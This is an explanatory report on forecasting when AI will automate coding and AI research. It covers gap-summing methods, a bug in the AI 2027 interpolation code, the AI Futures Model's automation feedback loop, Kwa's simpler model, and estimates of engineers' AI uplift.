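Suppose there are two gaps, and each is equally likely to take 1, 6 or 36 months to close. The median for each is 6 months, so the medians add up to 12. If the gaps are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 7, 7, 12, 37, 37, 42, 42 and 72 months. The median total is 37 months, about three times the sum of the medians.

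If the gaps are instead always equal in length, the possible totals are 2, 12 and 72 months, and the median is 12 again. Correlation therefore moves the median total back towards the sum of the gaps' medians and makes very short and very long totals more likely.

Lifland and Jurkovic used a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that if one of these skills is hard for AI, the others probably are too. A rough calculation using that correlation and a lognormal distribution for each of Lifland's seven gaps gives a median total of a little over 50 months.

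At the 2024 pace, closing the gaps would take 50 months from benchmark saturation at the end of 2026, which leads to early 2031. Lifland's published median was earlier, December 2028, mainly because the simulation let AI speed up research along the way. FutureSearch's median from the same method was January 2032, and Jurkovic's was in 2027.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

FutureSearch's medians add up to 32 months more than Lifland's. The gap for missing feedback accounts for 12 of those months, more than any other gap, and Schwarz called it FutureSearch's biggest disagreement with the other forecasters.

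Lifland estimated that working without automatic scoring would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work can be much harder to evaluate than this estimate assumed. He then kept only 10–50% of the result because he thought an AI able to finish long projects with tests would already have learned to do many vaguer subtasks. He had an AI model combine the three ranges and accepted its answer, which has a median of 6 months. Treating the ranges as independent lognormal quantities gives a median of only about 4 months.

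Jurkovic first calculated a gap of 12 to 24 months. He expected about half of that to be closed already, leaving 6 to 12 months, but he chose a median of 3 months, partly because he thought training on checkable tasks might carry over to other work.

FutureSearch noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting settings and seeing what worked, which is impossible without a score. Schwarz also argued that if a job takes a person six months, developers may need about that long to create training examples or to check an AI's attempts. It is then hard to see how they could build an AI for that job in much less than six months.

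Evidence from 2026 confirms that AI does far better on work that is easy to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates that the 50% time horizon on easy-to-verify software engineering (SWE) tasks that need few new ideas is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of 4. In two large software projects, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. They can write their own tests and keep improving the program until it passes, so most of their bad decisions do no lasting harm.

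Redwood Research also estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a half to a third as long as those on METR's tasks. Horizons on easy-to-check work are therefore 40 to 60 times as long as those on ordinary company work, a gap of between five and six doublings. At Lifland's three months per doubling, closing that gap would take 16 to 18 months.

This should be compared with four rows, not just the feedback row, because ordinary company work also involves larger codebases, parallel projects and specialized skills. Lifland's medians for those four rows add up to 12 months, and FutureSearch's to 34. Naam's comparison with company data found a gap of 33 to 41 times, where Redwood Research has 2 or 3. That would raise the estimate to about 28 months, although Naam's comparison used 80% horizons. Some of the difference comes from tasks that need new ideas, which a superhuman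 coder doesn't have to supply. Even so, Lifland's 12 months looks too short, and FutureSearch's 34 may be too long.

The gap may have a different cause from the one Schwarz gave. Developers can use checks on a model's work to train it, and the model can use them to correct itself as it works. Redwood Research thinks the larger drop in performance comes when the model can no longer check its own work, even if developers can still check it during training. If so, a shortage of training examples explains only part of the gap.

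Tests of whole research projects give a more mixed picture of coding. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each paper's authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. Their engineering is encouraging for the coding milestone because nobody supplied a test suite for the whole project. But they also drifted from their instructions, failed to back out of dead ends and misjudged their resources. These problems would also hurt an engineer working from a vague description.

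*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cautions that almost all the discouraging results it reviews on research agents come from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. But newer models still struggle with some research tasks. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, gave agents 45 AI development tasks with working baselines and scored the results on hidden tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing on average 29.7% of the distance to a perfect score. On tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%. People may not be able to reach a perfect score either, so these figures don't measure how far AI is behind human researchers.

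*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) compared AI with human work more directly by asking recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. This is strong evidence that the models are weak at research, but not that they are weak at coding.

### Whether RE-Bench adds anything

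titotal also found that the simulation never used the logistic fit. Each forecaster entered a judgement about the saturation date instead. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ended in November 2026. They then had to guess the time horizon at saturation and how fast it would be doubling, although METR had measured both quantities for current models.

The time-horizon trend alone gives a similar date. For the horizon to grow from 15 minutes to 2.7 hours takes about 3.5 doublings, or 16 months at the April 2025 rate, which gives mid-2026. A forecaster could have started from METR's measurements, left out RE-Bench and added the same later gaps.

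Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that the model might be better without RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon paper. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* still defends the use of judgement, arguing that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. That is a good reason to adjust a fitted date, but it doesn't excuse the original write-up for giving many readers the impression that the date came from the fit.

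### Gaps missing from the list

Another critic argued that people are bad at judging what a task requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. For example, people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Lifland accepted the warning, but replied that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from superhuman coding. The critic also noted that the list omits the ability to invent new ideas. Lifland answered that a superhuman coder doesn't need much of this ability, and that AI already has some.

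The allowance for unknown gaps is meant to cover such surprises. It makes up 13% of Lifland's summed medians and 20% of FutureSearch's. Schwarz's leading candidate for such a gap was coordination within a team of agents, which must decide which approach to try first, divide the work and put the pieces back together.

Gaps can appear and close, as Redwood Research found when it tried to automate safety research projects. Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of the work. Better instructions and software around the model fixed much of this. The main obstacle then became poor judgement, including a tendency to consider results good when they weren't. Neither problem has its own row in the table, though both overlap with missing feedback.

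No existing benchmark could show when AI reaches the later milestones, so forecasters have little evidence for correcting their estimates. For Lifland's forecast to match FutureSearch's 74.6 months with his other medians unchanged, the unknown gaps would have to take about 38 months, slightly longer than all his named gaps combined. The upper end of his 80% interval for the unknown gaps was 30 months.

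## Modelling how AI speeds up its own development

Lifland's benchmark-based median forecast moved about two years earlier when the model included AI speeding up research along the way. Forecasters had almost no measurements of that speed-up in April 2025, and they have since changed this part of the forecast more than any other.

### Why a trend in calendar time can mislead

AI progress comes from computing power, researchers and the ideas they produce. Extrapolating past time horizons by date leaves these causes out. AI companies have been adding computing power and staff very quickly, but at some point they will run short of chips, electricity, investors' money or people to hire. If AI has not automated coding by then, progress should slow.

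In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for this crudely by halving the growth rate of computing power from 2029 and the human contribution to progress from about 2028. In a later model from METR, a company's research staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then its yearly growth falls from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058.

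Slower hardware growth can have a large effect on a trend. METR assumes that better software multiplies effective compute by five each year. Hardware multiplies it by another 2.6, for a total of 13. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months at that rate. If hardware growth fell to 1.25-fold a year and software kept its pace, effective compute would grow only 6.25-fold a year, and each doubling would take 6.3 months. Software progress would probably slow down too, because researchers need computing power for their experiments.

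AI labour has the opposite effect. As AI does more of the coding, research speeds up and the horizon grows faster than the old trend. Which effect dominates depends on when automation comes. Early automation speeds up research while companies are still expanding quickly. If automation comes late, the expansion slows first and delays it further. A model with both effects therefore makes early dates earlier and late dates later than a straight-line extrapolation would.

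### From biological anchors to the AI Futures Model

Instead of extending a calendar trend, forecasters can estimate how much computing power the milestone requires and then predict when a company will have it. Early versions of this method compared computers with the brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, based on the brain's operations per second, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used similar reasoning around 2000 to predict the late 2020s.

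In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to *train* something like a human brain, and forecast how far better algorithms would reduce that amount. Cotra's median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model took its training requirement from the same method but added the effect of AI on the speed of research. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. Epoch AI programmed a version for Davidson's report and presents it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch's own model, *GATE* (2025), also starts from a training requirement based on the brain, and it models the effects of automation on the whole economy. In the model, automation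 raises output, which can pay for more chips, although companies face extra costs if they expand too quickly.

GATE's median settings give a date of 2034 for AI able to do almost everything. Davidson's settings originally gave 2040, but with newer data on computing power and algorithms, his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The correction is large because of algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing power, but put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was actually about 200%. Over ten years, algorithms become 14 times as efficient at the first rate and 59,000 times as efficient at the second. Cotra had warned that this part of the Bio Anchors report rested on very little research.

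The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, keeps the feedback loop but estimates the effective compute required for an automated coder by extending METR's time-horizon trend. This replaces a doubtful comparison between brains and computers with measurements of AI doing programming tasks, but adds uncertainty about how long a time horizon an automated coder needs and how the trend's slope will change. The model also treats coding and research taste separately, whereas Davidson's used a single list of tasks.

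### The coding loop, step by step

The model uses the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. It converts the record of horizons by release date into horizons by effective compute, extends that curve to the required horizon, and takes the effective compute at that point. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve, which the modellers place so that it reaches 100% at this level of compute and matches their estimate of present coding uplift. The curve levels off at 105%, because one with a ceiling of exactly 100% would never reach 100%.

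The rest of the coding stage is a loop of six steps.

1. **Coding labour on each task.** For task *i*, this is *G*ᵢ = *H*ᵢ + ηᵢ*A*ᵢ. *H*ᵢ is the human labour on the task, *A*ᵢ is the computing power spent running AI on it, and ηᵢ is the labour that each unit of computing power provides. ηᵢ is zero until AI can do the task and then rises as AI improves.
2. **Total coding labour.** The model combines the tasks as *L* = (average of *G*ᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2. Economists call this a CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". A negative ρ means that plenty of labour on one task makes up only weakly for a shortage on another.
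3. **Experiment throughput.** The rate at which a company gets experiments done is *X* = [*w*(*K*^0.65)^κ + (1 − *w*)(*L*^0.5)^κ]^(1/κ). *K* is the computing power for experiments, *w* is the weight it receives, and κ is −0.155. The exponent of 0.5 means that four times as much coding labour is worth only twice as much, because people and programs working in parallel get in each other's way.
4. **Research effort.** This is *R* = *T* × *X*, where *T* is the average research taste of whoever is choosing the experiments.
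5. **Software efficiency.** Efficiency *S* improves at the rate d*S*/d*t* = *kRS*^(1−β). *k* is a constant that sets the units, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the proportional growth rate, *kR*/*S*^β, which falls as software improves unless research effort rises.
6. **Effective compute.** This is *E* = *C* × *S*, where *C* is training compute. A higher *E* lets AI do more coding tasks, which starts the loop again.

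### One pass round the loop

In this example, human coding labour, experiment compute, research taste and software efficiency all start at 1, and AI can do half of all coding tasks. The engineers move to the other half, so each of those tasks gets 2 units of human labour. AI supplies 10 units of labour on each task it can do.

The example also uses some illustrative values. Without AI, software efficiency triples and training compute grows 3.6-fold each year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses these estimates from Epoch. β is 0.65, the middle of METR's range, and *w* is 0.6. With that weight, unlimited coding labour would make research 27 times as fast, within the AI Futures Project's very wide 90% interval of 2 to 201.

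| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total coding labour | (0.5 × 10⁻² + 0.5 × 2⁻²)^(−1/2) | 2.77 |
| Coding labour after losses from parallel work | 2.77^0.5 | 1.67 |
| Experiment throughput | (0.6 + 0.4 × 1.67^−0.155)^(−1/0.155) | 1.22 |
| Research effort, with taste unchanged | 1 × 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Yearly growth in software efficiency | 3^1.22 | 3.8-fold |
| Software efficiency after one month | 3.8^(1/12) | 1.12 |
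| Effective compute after one month | 1.12 × 3.6^(1/12) | 1.24 |

Without AI, effective compute would have grown by 22% in the month instead of 24%. Measured in doublings, 2.77 times the coding labour makes overall progress only 10% faster. The effect is smaller because parallel work wastes some of the labour, experiments still need computing power, and part of the growth in effective compute comes from larger training runs, which faster coding does not enlarge.

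To complete the loop, assume that AI needs about 20 times as much effective compute to go from doing half the tasks to doing 73%, which is within METR's range. The first month's growth then raises the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 51.8%. Experiment compute has grown too, so research effort rises from 1.22 to 1.29. But software is now 12% more efficient and therefore harder to improve, which cuts the return on that effort by 7%. In the second month, software's growth rate is 1.20 times its original value, slightly lower than in the first. If staff doubled every year, it would be 1.21 times. A feedback loop can therefore raise the pace of progress without making progress accelerate from month to month.

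These values probably make the loop too weak, because the AI Futures Project estimates that AI has already sped up overall progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. In the example, reaching that speed through coding alone would take nearly 190 times the original coding labour, or about 55 times if *w* were 0.5. More likely, coding labour matters more than the example assumes, or AI already helps with other parts of research.

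The loop might also accelerate without new hardware, a possibility that matters most once AI does all the research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses an equation from the economist Jones in which software efficiency grows at the rate θ*R*^λ/*S*^β, where *R* is research input, *S* is the level of efficiency and θ is a constant. A λ below 1 reflects the waste from parallel work. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the AI labour the chips can run. *R* is then proportional to *S*, so the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(λ−β) and rises over time if λ is greater than β. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* expresses the same condition as *r* > 1, where *r* corresponds to λ/β.

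The AI Futures Model has a similar condition, but applies it to research taste instead of the number of workers, because a larger workforce would soon run short of computing power for experiments. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of the research speed-up faster than the last in 38% of simulations. Whether this happens affects takeoff much more than it affects when the automated coder arrives.

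### What the loop leaves out

The model's division of coding into tasks may miss part of how engineers use AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who wrote a summary of the model after meeting its authors, cited an estimate that AI was writing over 70% of Anthropic's code by October 2025, but noted that most of this code had little value. When code takes little effort to produce, engineers have AI write more of it, including programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. The model treats AI as taking over a fixed list of tasks, so the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to where a company stands on the model's curve.

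The model also gives training, experiments and running AI coders fixed shares of a company's computing power, whereas a real company would move computing power to wherever it helped most. Kwa asked why the model did not do this, and its developers replied that they had lacked the time and that even defining the best allocation was difficult. For example, a company that cared only about having the best AI model it could on 31 December would use all its computing power for experiments for months and then switch it all to training.

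In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues corrected two other simplifications in the model. The first was an assumption, used in calibration, that humans alone produced the present rate of progress. This was nearly true when AI barely helped. As AI began to help more, the assumption made the model underestimate how fast effective compute was growing, and therefore how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon required. The model then included AI's help when projecting future progress, so it predicted the automated coder too early.

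The second correction added the time needed to train a new AI model before a company can benefit from a better algorithm. The older version had let the company benefit immediately. Simulating the training run makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, cited this as a reason to suspect that other delays were still missing. The schedules for computing power and staff had not changed since December 2025, although Halstead had come to expect more investment in computing power than they assumed.

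### The error in the April 2025 code

The April 2025 forecast modelled AI's help much more simply. Lifland estimated a research progress multiplier of about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 for a superhuman coder. The simulation filled in the values between them, because AI would speed up research well before it reached that milestone.

Lifland meant to interpolate the *added* speed, which is the multiplier minus one. This rises from 0.1 to 7.5. The idea was that going from a 10% speed-up to 20% is about as hard as going from 100% to 200%, so the added speed should grow by the same factor in each equal stretch of progress. Halfway to the milestone, it is the geometric mean of the two values:

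√(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 0.87, which gives a multiplier of 1.87

The code did not subtract the one, so it took the geometric mean of the multipliers themselves:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

The two methods agree at the starting point and at the milestone, and differ everywhere else. The table also extends them backwards from the starting point, by half the distance from there to the milestone.

| Position between the start and the milestone | Intended multiplier | Multiplier in the code |
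|---|---|---|
| Half the distance before the start | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| Start | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| One quarter | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| Halfway | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| Three quarters | 3.55 | 5.10 |
| Superhuman coder | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The first row shows how the critic titotal exposed the problem. When run backwards in time, the code implied that earlier AI had made research slower than it would have been without AI. A multiplier below 1 makes no sense when the baseline is research without AI, because researchers could simply ignore any AI that slowed them down.

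A rough calculation shows why the mistake mattered. Suppose the milestone is 60 months away at the 2024 pace and algorithms account for half of progress, so that a multiplier of *m* makes overall progress (1 + *m*)/2 times as fast. When the speedup is averaged over the whole distance, the intended method shortens the wait to 39 months and the code shortens it to 31. This 8-month difference is close to the 9-month shift in the median that Lifland found when he corrected the full simulation.

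*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges the bug and reports that fixing it, together with the changes Lifland made in May 2025, moves the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 falls from about 55% to about 30%. The response describes corrections of this size as normal for a young field. That is fair, but the model was published without a simple plot of the multiplier for past years, which would have revealed the bug.

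Fixing the bug does not show that the intended curve was right. The AI Futures Project compared both curves with six people's estimates of how much earlier models had sped up research, and the intended curve fitted much better than the one in the code. Those estimates came from two of the project's own forecasters, three scholars working on its projects and one author of the original forecast, so the comparison tests whether the curve matches the forecasters' beliefs more than whether it matches actual speedups. The correction also improves the model's fit to past time horizons if growth is superexponential, but worsens it if growth is exponential. The project attributes the better fit largely to luck.

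### Why the December 2025 dates were later

With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth, the April time-horizon method put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The December model put it in December 2031, almost five years later. The AI Futures Project divides the change roughly as follows.

| Change in the model | Later by about |
|---|---|
| Less effect from AI labour before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
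| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments included as an input | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

The first row is the largest. One of its two causes is lower estimates of the speed-up from AI systems that fall short of a superhuman coder. The interpolation bug accounts for about half of that reduction. The rest comes from the interpolation method itself, which gave higher estimates of early speed-ups than the new model even when the code applied it correctly.

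The other cause is diminishing returns. In the April model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the equation for software efficiency, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate only at first. The extra progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, and the growth rate drifts back towards what it would have been. Unless AI's contribution keeps growing, software ends up ahead of its old path by a factor of 2^(1/β). With β at 0.65, that factor is 2.9, or about one year of progress if efficiency triples every year.

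The change in the third row of the table also moved the date later, because AI coders contribute less to research when experiments must wait for computing power. Together, the first and third rows account for three of the five years. The newer model therefore moved the date later mainly because it gave AI labour less influence on research. Only about 0.6 years came from the 80% time horizon growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. If AI helps research earlier and more widely than the December model assumed, much of those three years could disappear.

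### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Kwa published a model with eight, which took about 15 hours to build and write up. It has two equations:

d*S*/d*t* = (*H*/(1 − *f*))^*a* × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E*½/(*CS*))^*v*)

*H* is human research labour, *C* is computing power, *S* is software efficiency, and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. *a* and ζ set how much research benefits from labour and computing power, respectively, and β again measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. *E*½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly *f* rises as effective compute grows.

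The term *H*/(1 − *f*) represents people concentrating on the tasks AI can't do. If AI handles half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human attention, so research labour effectively doubles. The worked example above gave 2.77 for coding labour at the same level of automation, because the AI Futures Model lets abundant AI labour on some tasks make up for a little of the shortage on others. Kwa's model doesn't allow this, so the tasks AI can't do are always the bottleneck.

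Kwa also made the model conservative in other ways. AI approaches full automation but never reaches it, and the model leaves out growth in the time horizon. It also doesn't treat research taste as a separate factor that could cause a later burst of progress. With a starting *f* between 25% and 50% in January 2026, the median simulation still reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. This milestone differs slightly from an automated coder because it covers all of AI research and leaves people doing the last 1%. By 2035, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

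Automation accounts for only a small part of that increase. At 99% automation, effective labour is 100 times human labour, but *a* lies between about 0.1 and 0.35, so research becomes only 1.6 to 5 times faster. Most of the rest comes from computing power, which would grow several hundredfold by 2035 on Kwa's schedule. This helps explain why the date barely changes when Kwa varies the importance of labour relative to computing power. The forecast therefore depends heavily on companies continuing to add computing power. Kwa uses a single schedule for that growth, so the spread of dates does not include the chance that investment falls short.

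Of the parameters Kwa did vary, β and *v* matter most. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median only to 2034. The median moves past 2036 only if β is high and automation is also slow (a low *v*), so that AI needs at least 37 times as much effective compute to go from automating half the tasks to 73%. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That conclusion is too strong, given that Kwa considers the model's inputs educated guesses. A member of the AI Futures Project called the model's confidence in 99% automation before 2040 implausible, and Kwa agreed that a considered view should be more uncertain.

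Kwa prefers a simpler model partly because readers can check its eight assumptions instead of having to trust whoever chose the larger model's 33. The larger model also depends on a definition of time horizon that becomes vague for projects lasting years, and a small change in how fast the horizon accelerates can shift its forecast date for an automated coder by two decades. Kwa would rather estimate directly how much work AI can do.

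The AI Futures Project agrees that simpler models are better when other things are equal. But in its response to titotal, it argues that forecasters who leave out an important process will usually adjust for it by intuition afterwards, and that including it in the model is more transparent because others can change it. The project's website lets users switch off several features, and in its tests a handful of parameters accounted for most of the variation in the results. The argument for including important processes is strongest for takeoff, which Kwa's model leaves out.

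The extra detail has helped less in forecasting the date of automated coding. Both models put the median in the early 2030s with the settings their authors chose at the time, but this is weak confirmation because Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and kept much of its structure. The more useful result is that a forecast of this kind can be made without the time horizon, using the share of work AI can do now and how quickly that share is rising. Kwa suggests estimating both from repeated studies of how much AI speeds up engineers.

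## Extending the trends in engineers' speed-up and in company revenue

In February 2026, Kwa argued in his note for METR that even rough estimates of coding uplift could narrow a forecast more than time horizons can. Members of the AI Futures Project doubted this because they had little evidence about the size of the uplift or its trend. By August they had made uplift their preferred method. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs or how sharply the horizon trend will bend, so the AI Futures Project added two other methods, which it calls anchors, for estimating the effective compute required. One extends the trend in coding uplift, and the other the trend in the leading AI company's revenue.

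### From a twofold to a twentyfold speed-up

AI that gives engineers no help has an uplift of 1, so the speed that AI *adds* is the uplift minus one. The project assumes that this added speed grows exponentially. If *U* is the present uplift and *D* is the doubling time of the added speed, then after *t* months

uplift = 1 + (*U* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*D*)

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Extended backwards, his curve gives an uplift of 1.5 in March 2026 and 1.25 in October 2025. Unlike the multiplier in the April 2025 code, it never falls below 1.

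For the speed-up to go from 2x to 20x, the added speed must rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, since 2^4.25 is about 19. At 5 months per doubling, this takes 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The full AI Futures Model implies a higher required speed-up, with a median of 32x. The project expects the true figure to be a little lower, because the model leaves out cases where AI can do a coding task but less efficiently than a person. At 32x, the added speed must reach 31, which takes 4.95 doublings, or 25 months.

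Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, think the added speed is doubling more slowly than Anthropic's staff surveys suggest. The table shows how much the doubling time matters.

| Doubling time of the added speed | Months from 2x to 20x | Months from 2x to 32x |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 15 | 17 |
| 5 months | 21 | 25 |
| 7 months | 30 | 35 |
| 10 months | 42 | 50 |

A longer doubling time lengthens every doubling before the forecast date, while a higher requirement only adds doublings at the end. Even a requirement of 100x would delay Kokotajlo's date by just 12 months. Uncertainty about the requirement matters much more in forecasts based on time horizons, since Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon covered almost 14 doublings.

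A reader of the August forecast raised a more basic objection to the requirement, which is that even a large speed-up doesn't show that AI could do engineers' jobs without them. Under the full model's formula for coding labour, a company with unlimited AI labour would reach a 20x uplift once AI could do 86% of coding tasks, but it would still need engineers for the other 14%. If those tasks are much harder for AI than the rest, the automated coder could arrive long after uplift passes 20x.

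The full model handles this better than the three-parameter version. Its automation curve depends on the present uplift, the spread of difficulty among coding tasks, and the capability level at which AI alone could replace the engineers. The horizon and revenue anchors supply that level directly. With the uplift anchor, the forecaster instead enters the doubling time of the added speed, and the model calculates the level from the shape of the curve. The added speed grows nearly exponentially until full automation approaches, when it doubles faster.

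### How much AI speeds up engineers today

Controlled experiments give the lowest estimates. In a February update on its developer productivity studies, METR (2026) describes paying experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects. Before starting, the developers listed their tasks and estimated how long each would take without AI. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. According to *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the analysis adjusts for those estimates, so chance differences in difficulty between the AI and non-AI tasks shouldn't look like an effect of AI.

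In METR's early 2025 study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, although neither result rules out a small slowdown. This means they worked about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, respectively. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on the speed-up.

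METR considers the later results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and what they worked on. More developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

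Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to an hour each and makes no difference to the other seven. The total falls from 100 hours to 73, an uplift of 1.37. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the experiment finds no uplift. The bias in METR's experiment is probably smaller, but METR can't measure it. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so their recorded times are unreliable.

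Engineers at AI companies report much larger gains. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 4x with Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. But self-reports can be badly wrong. In METR's early-2025 study, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about that much. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7x for all labour in AI research, and the figure for coding alone should be higher. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between these sources.

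Anthropic's code output offers a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Compared with 2021–2024, each contributor merged 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as much in the second. But the July note from METR shows that eight times as much code can correspond to very different coding speeds. Engineers who used to spend half their time coding must be coding 23 times as fast if they now spend 17% of their time on it, but only 4.2 times as fast if they now spend 95%.

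Both figures assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI often writes more lines to do the same job, and much of the extra code has little value. For example, METR staff have had AI build a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. An uplift of 2x is therefore still plausible, although the output figures suggest it may be too low.

The forecast is fairly sensitive to this starting value. With Kokotajlo's other two estimates unchanged, a present uplift of 1.04 gives a wait of 44 months, until April 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives a wait of 13 months, until September 2027.

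### How fast the speed-up is growing

Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time starts from the two Anthropic surveys. The added speed rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. But Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The AI Futures Project therefore used the date when a model on the trend would have reached the same score. This in effect counts the seven months as a little over a year of normal progress and lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised the estimate to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

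Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but a constant bias would affect the level more than the growth rate. If they always report three times the true added speed, the true values are 0.083 and 1 instead of 0.25 and 3. Present uplift falls from 4x to 2x, but added speed still grows twelvefold, so its doubling time stays the same. The correction delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder by 1.6 doublings, or 8 months at Kokotajlo's rate.

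This works only if the bias multiplies the *added* speed. If employees instead overstate their total speed by 20%, the true uplifts are 1.04 and 3.33. The added speed then grew 56-fold, and the uncorrected doubling time is 1.2 months instead of 2. The estimate is fragile because the added speed in 2025 was so small that a modest measurement error changes the number of doublings by several.

A growing bias would instead make the doubling time look too short. If employees were right in 2025 but overstated the added speed threefold in 2026, it really rose from 0.25 to 1. That is only two doublings, so the corrected doubling time is 6.3 months instead of 3.5. METR's July note gives some reason to suspect that the bias grew. It points out that engineers may use AI partly because it's fun or convenient, and that the resulting waste probably grows with uplift.

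If Kokotajlo's estimates are right, employees exaggerated their speed-up more in April 2026 than in September 2025. His curve gives a speed-up of 1.22x for September 2025, close to what employees reported, but 1.57x for April 2026, when they reported 4x. He therefore accepts nearly all of the added speed reported in the earlier survey and about a fifth of that reported in the later one.

The surveys also weren't directly comparable. The 1.25x was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The project describes the 4x as a geometric mean, but METR calls it a median and says it measures uplift in output, which may include work other than coding. Heavy users probably gained more than their colleagues, so a matched sample might have shown a lower initial speed-up and even faster growth.

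The code figures also support fast growth. Output above the old level rose from 1.5 times that level to 7 times in about half a year, which is 2.2 doublings. Most of the increase came in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview, so it may reflect one unusually good model more than a lasting trend. Halstead suggests the trend could also slow if AI's technical skill improves faster than its judgement and trustworthiness, because those weaknesses could start to hold uplift back more than they have so far.

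### Automated code without much faster research

Google's experience shows that AI can write much more of a company's code without significantly speeding up its research. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. Yet in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved.

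According to the report, as covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

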